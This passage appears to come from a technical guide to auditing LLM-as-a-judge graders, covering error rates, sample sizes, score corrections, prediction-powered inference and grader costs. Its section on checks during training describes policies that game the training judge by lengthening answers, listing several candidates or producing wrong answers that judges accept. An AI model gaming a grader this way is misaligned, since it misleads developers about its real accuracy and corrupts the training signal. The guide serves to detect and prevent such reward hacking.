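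The annotators shouldn't see the grader's verdict or know which system wrote the answer. Two should label every answer independently, and a third should settle disagreements, because human mistakes can obscure a grader's low error rate. On TriviaQA, each of Thakur and colleagues' annotators differed from the majority on about 1.5% of answers. If annotators wrongly rejected correct legal answers at that rate, they would create about nine apparent false positives per 1,000 answers, as many as the judge actually made.

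Annotators also need an "unclear" option, and a published audit should report the unclear cases separately instead of counting them as agreement.

### What a small sample can rule out

If an audit finds no false positives among n wrong answers, it shows with 95% confidence only that the grader's false-positive rate is below about 3/n. A grader that accepts a share r of wrong answers has a (1 − r)ⁿ chance of accepting none of the n, and this chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. With 50 wrong answers, the rate could still be about 6%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 wrong answers.

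Here n counts only the answers that people rejected. If a system gets 90% of questions right, annotators have to label about 500 random answers to find 50 wrong ones. Taking wrong answers only from those the grader rejected would be quicker, but the sample would contain no false positives, which are wrong answers the grader accepted.

A judge's false-positive rate can also be higher than a clean sample of its accepted answers suggests. If people checked 100 accepted legal answers and found no errors, up to 3% of all 621 accepted answers, or about 19, could still be wrong. The judge correctly rejected another 271 wrong answers, so its false-positive rate could be 19 / 290, or more than 6%.

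The uncertainty is also large when an audit does find errors. Three false positives among 50 wrong answers give a rate of 6%, but the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 17%. An audit should report both error rates with their intervals. Arawjo's software package, evalstats, gives no statistics for fewer than 15 human labels. That is a reasonable minimum for correcting an average, but if an audit finds no false positives among 15 wrong answers, the true rate could still be nearly 20%.

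### Correcting the average score

A grader's observed score combines the right answers it accepts with the wrong ones, where a is again the false-positive rate and b the false-negative rate:

observed score = (1 − b) × true accuracy + a × (1 − true accuracy)

Solving for the true accuracy gives

true accuracy = (observed score − a) / (1 − a − b)

The denominator is J, which also sets the strength of the training signal. In the legal study, the judge accepted 62.1% of answers, a was 3.2% and b was 15%:

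(0.621 − 0.032) / (1 − 0.032 − 0.15) = 0.589 / 0.818 = 0.72

This has to match the 72% that people accepted, because the error rates came from the same answers. The formula is useful when the judge grades new answers that nobody has labelled. If the judge accepted 50% of another system's answers with the same error rates, the corrected score would be about 57%.

Epidemiologists have long used this formula, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges and shows that a judge overstates accuracy when true accuracy is below a / (a + b) and understates it when true accuracy is higher. For the legal judge, that threshold is about 18%, so it would underrate almost any useful system. If a were 30% and b were 10%, the threshold would be 75%, and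 the judge would overrate most systems and underrate only the best.

The corrected score also needs a margin of error that covers the uncertainty in a and b. For large samples, the 95% margin is approximately

1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × a(1 − a)/m₀ + θ² × b(1 − b)/m₁] / (1 − a − b)

Here p is the observed score on n answers and θ is the corrected score. Humans labeled m₀ answers as wrong and m₁ as right. Lee and colleagues add small adjustments for limited samples.

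They also calculate how best to divide the labels between right and wrong answers. With the legal judge's error rates, their rule would put about 156 of 200 labels on right answers and 44 on wrong ones, because most of the uncertainty comes from b. This split makes the corrected score slightly more precise, but it is a poor check for leniency because the judge's false-positive rate could be about 7% even if it accepted none of the 44 wrong answers.

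### Combining human and judge labels

A developer with 200 human labels could also ignore the judge and report the human score on those 200 answers. Lee and colleagues worked out when correcting the judge's scores gives a more precise result than using the human labels alone. If the judge's two error rates are equal, both must be below about 15%, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of answers. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses, was accurate enough.

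*Prediction-powered inference* is another way to combine the two kinds of label. It starts with the human score on the labelled answers and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts on a larger set:

estimate = human score + λ × (judge's score on unlabelled answers − judge's score on labelled answers)

If the judge scores the unlabelled answers higher than the labelled ones, the labelled sample was probably a little harder than average, so the method raises the estimate. The original method sets λ to 1. A later version, PPI++, sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, which reduces the influence of a poor judge.

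The table compares the methods using the legal judge's error rates and invented sample sizes. People label 200 random answers, and the judge grades those and 1,000 others. Each estimate is the average that method would give over many samples.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw score on the 1,000 answers | 62.1% | ±3.0 points |
| Human score on the 200 answers | 72.0% | ±6.2 points |
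| Correction with a and b | 72.0% | ±6.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 72.0% | ±5.4 points |
| PPI++ | 72.0% | ±4.5 points |

The raw score has the narrowest margin but misses the true value by ten points. PPI++ does about as well as having people grade 380 answers. The correction with a and b does slightly worse than the 200 human labels alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) likewise identifies conditions under which prediction-powered methods are more precise than the error-rate correction.

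The error-rate correction remains valid even if the labelled set has an unusual share of right answers, as long as a and b are the same for the labelled and new answers. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can give a biased result in that case. It needs labelled answers that are typical of the ones under test, or weights that correct for the difference.

How much the judge helps depends on ρ², the squared correlation between its scores and the human ones. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and is too poor to use below 0.2. If the judge grades unlimited answers, PPI++ makes each human label worth as much as 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels without the judge. That is about 1.7 labels when ρ² is 0.4 and 1.25 when it is 0.2. The legal judge's ρ² is about 0.57, so each label is worth about 2.3.

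*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) describes a version of these methods that keeps only the comparisons on which GPT-5.2 is likely to agree with people. GPT-5.2 matched human preferences on only 68% of about 55,000 comparisons, so there were many poor labels to remove. These were judgements of preference, so the results may not apply to grading correctness.

Most versions also assume that earlier results don't affect which answers people label next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) removes this assumption when ranking models. Auditors break the assumption if they look for more errors wherever they have just found some, and simple intervals for their results can then be wrong.

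### Comparing systems with different error rates

A correction based on one system's answers can be wrong for another system. Suppose two systems each get 60% of questions right. System A writes short answers, and the judge makes errors at the same rates as in the legal study. System B writes longer answers, which give the judge more text to match, so a rises to 15% and b falls to 5%.

The judge accepts 52.3% of A's answers and 63.0% of B's. Correcting both scores with A's error rates gives 60.0% for A and 73.1% for B. The correction widens a false gap from 10.7 points to 13.1, because it divides the gap by J, which is less than 1.

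*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a much larger distortion in practice. The study compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic knowledge. Two judges graded the answers, and both were much better at grading Qwen's than Gemma's. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

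| Estimate | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction made the wrong result look more convincing, and its 95% intervals excluded zero for both judges. Using separate error rates avoided this false confidence, but with Mistral Large the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points, too wide to be useful. PPI++ gave the right leader but greatly overstated the lead. With a judge this poor, it is sensible to rely on human grades or not to claim a winner.

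Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between the two values, with intervals. A clear difference rules out a shared correction, but a shared correction can still mislead when there is no clear difference. On mathematics questions, for example, the intervals for the difference included zero and the two models performed almost equally well, yet the shared correction put Gemma 5.7 or 8.9 points behind, depending on the judge.

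High agreement with people doesn't solve this problem either. Arawjo simulated statistical tests on raw judge scores and found that, for many measures of agreement on numerical scales, false findings were most likely when agreement was "almost perfect". One likely reason is that a very consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a slight bias towards one system can look statistically significant.

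A grader's error rates also change when the model it grades is trained. In the audit by Yang and colleagues, the training judge had no false positives and a false-negative rate of 11 / 56, or 19.6%, on the model's answers before training. After training, the judge gave the model a score of 59%. Correcting that score with the earlier rate gives 0.59 / 0.804, or 73%, which is further from the human figure of 64% than the raw score. A developer therefore needs new labels for the trained model's answers before correcting its score.

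### Checks during training

A developer can detect many changes in a policy's answers without waiting for human labels. The most useful comparison is between the policy's original answers to a fixed set of questions kept out of training and its new answers to the same questions.

| Check | Warning sign | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | Answers keep getting longer | The policy writes full sentences |
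| Number of candidates | More answers name several | Some questions ask for a list |
| Containment score minus exact-match score | The gap widens | The policy adds harmless words |
| Second judge from another model family | It rejects more of the answers that the training judge accepts | The second judge dislikes a new phrasing |
| Human audit | People reject more of the accepted answers | The annotators have become stricter |

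Each check catches cases that others miss. The *MASKSEARCH* agent, for example, answered with short lists of candidates, which a count of candidates would have caught but a check of answer length alone would have missed. Comparing containment scores with exact-match scores is an easy way to detect extra words, but someone still has to read them to find out whether they do any harm.

When a second judge grades the same answers, the direction of disagreement matters more than the overall rate. A growing number of answers that only the training judge accepts suggests the policy is exploiting that judge. But agreement between the judges doesn't prove the answers are right, since a policy can learn to produce wrong answers that both accept.

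Human audits are still necessary, but a small one can catch widespread errors. If 5% of accepted answers are wrong, a random sample of 50 accepted answers has a 92% chance of including at least one wrong answer. If only 1% are wrong, the chance is 39%.

The checks should start early and continue throughout training, because some policies in Egashira and colleagues' experiments exploited the grader within about 50 steps, while the policies in Liu and colleagues' experiments took hundreds. A developer could run the automatic checks every few dozen steps and human audits less often, adding an audit whenever an automatic measure changes sharply. The developer should keep random samples separate from answers chosen because they look suspicious, since only the random samples give an unbiased error rate.

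### Grader designs and their costs

A more elaborate judge isn't necessarily more accurate. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, compared five judge designs. The simplest put the whole marking guide in one prompt. The others had a model rewrite the guide in more detail, graded each required item separately, split the guide into weighted sub-criteria, or tuned the prompt automatically on synthetic examples.

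The graded material was school essays, responses to harmful requests, written biology answers and records of agents ordering DNA. Experts had marked all of it on numerical scales. Scoring such material is quite different from matching a short answer to a reference, so the results are only a rough guide to that task.

The single prompt was the most reliable design overall. On the harmful requests, GPT-4.1's marks differed from the experts' by an average of 9.8% of the scale with the single prompt, 23.5% with sub-criteria, 43.6% with the rewritten guide and 46.9% with the tuned prompt. Dev and colleagues suggest that tuning may have fitted the prompts too closely to the synthetic examples.

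Grading items separately helped some weaker models. On the biology answers, it cut the error of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, from 26.3% to 15.5%. GPT-4.1's error rose from 12.0% to 14.4%, though chance could explain a change that small.

With the single prompt, GPT-4.1 graded 47 essays in ten seconds for about $0.19, at July 2025 prices. A person without marking expertise took about five hours and cost $300. GPT-4.1's marks were also slightly closer to the experts', but only three non-experts took part. Neither figure includes the cost of the expert marks needed to check the results.

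Dev and colleagues didn't estimate the cost of string rules, but they cost almost nothing to run because they need no model. At the price for grading essays, a judge costs about $4 per 1,000 answers. Short factual answers should cost less to grade because they contain less text.

A developer can combine the two methods by accepting exact matches automatically and sending every other answer to the judge. This saves money and stops the judge from rejecting answers that match the reference exactly. Containment is a poor choice for the first step because it would accept answers that list several candidates or mention the reference only to reject it. Automatically rejecting every answer that fails containment would be just as bad, because it would reject correct answers that use an alias.

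The saving depends on how often the policy's answer exactly matches the reference. Song and colleagues' trained agent matched it on 58% of HotpotQA questions, so the judge would have to grade only 42% of its answers, at a cost of about $1.70 per 1,000 answers. When Jayadas and colleagues began training, fewer than 5% of answers were exact matches, so the combination would have saved almost nothing.

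One pass through 8,000 questions with eight rollouts each needs 64,000 verdicts. At the essay price, using a judge alone would cost about $260, and combining it with exact matching would cost about $110 if 58% of answers were exact matches. If people took a minute per short answer at RAND's rate of $60 an hour, two annotators could label 200 answers for about $400. An audit of 50 accepted answers would cost about $100, cheap enough to repeat several times even in a small training run.
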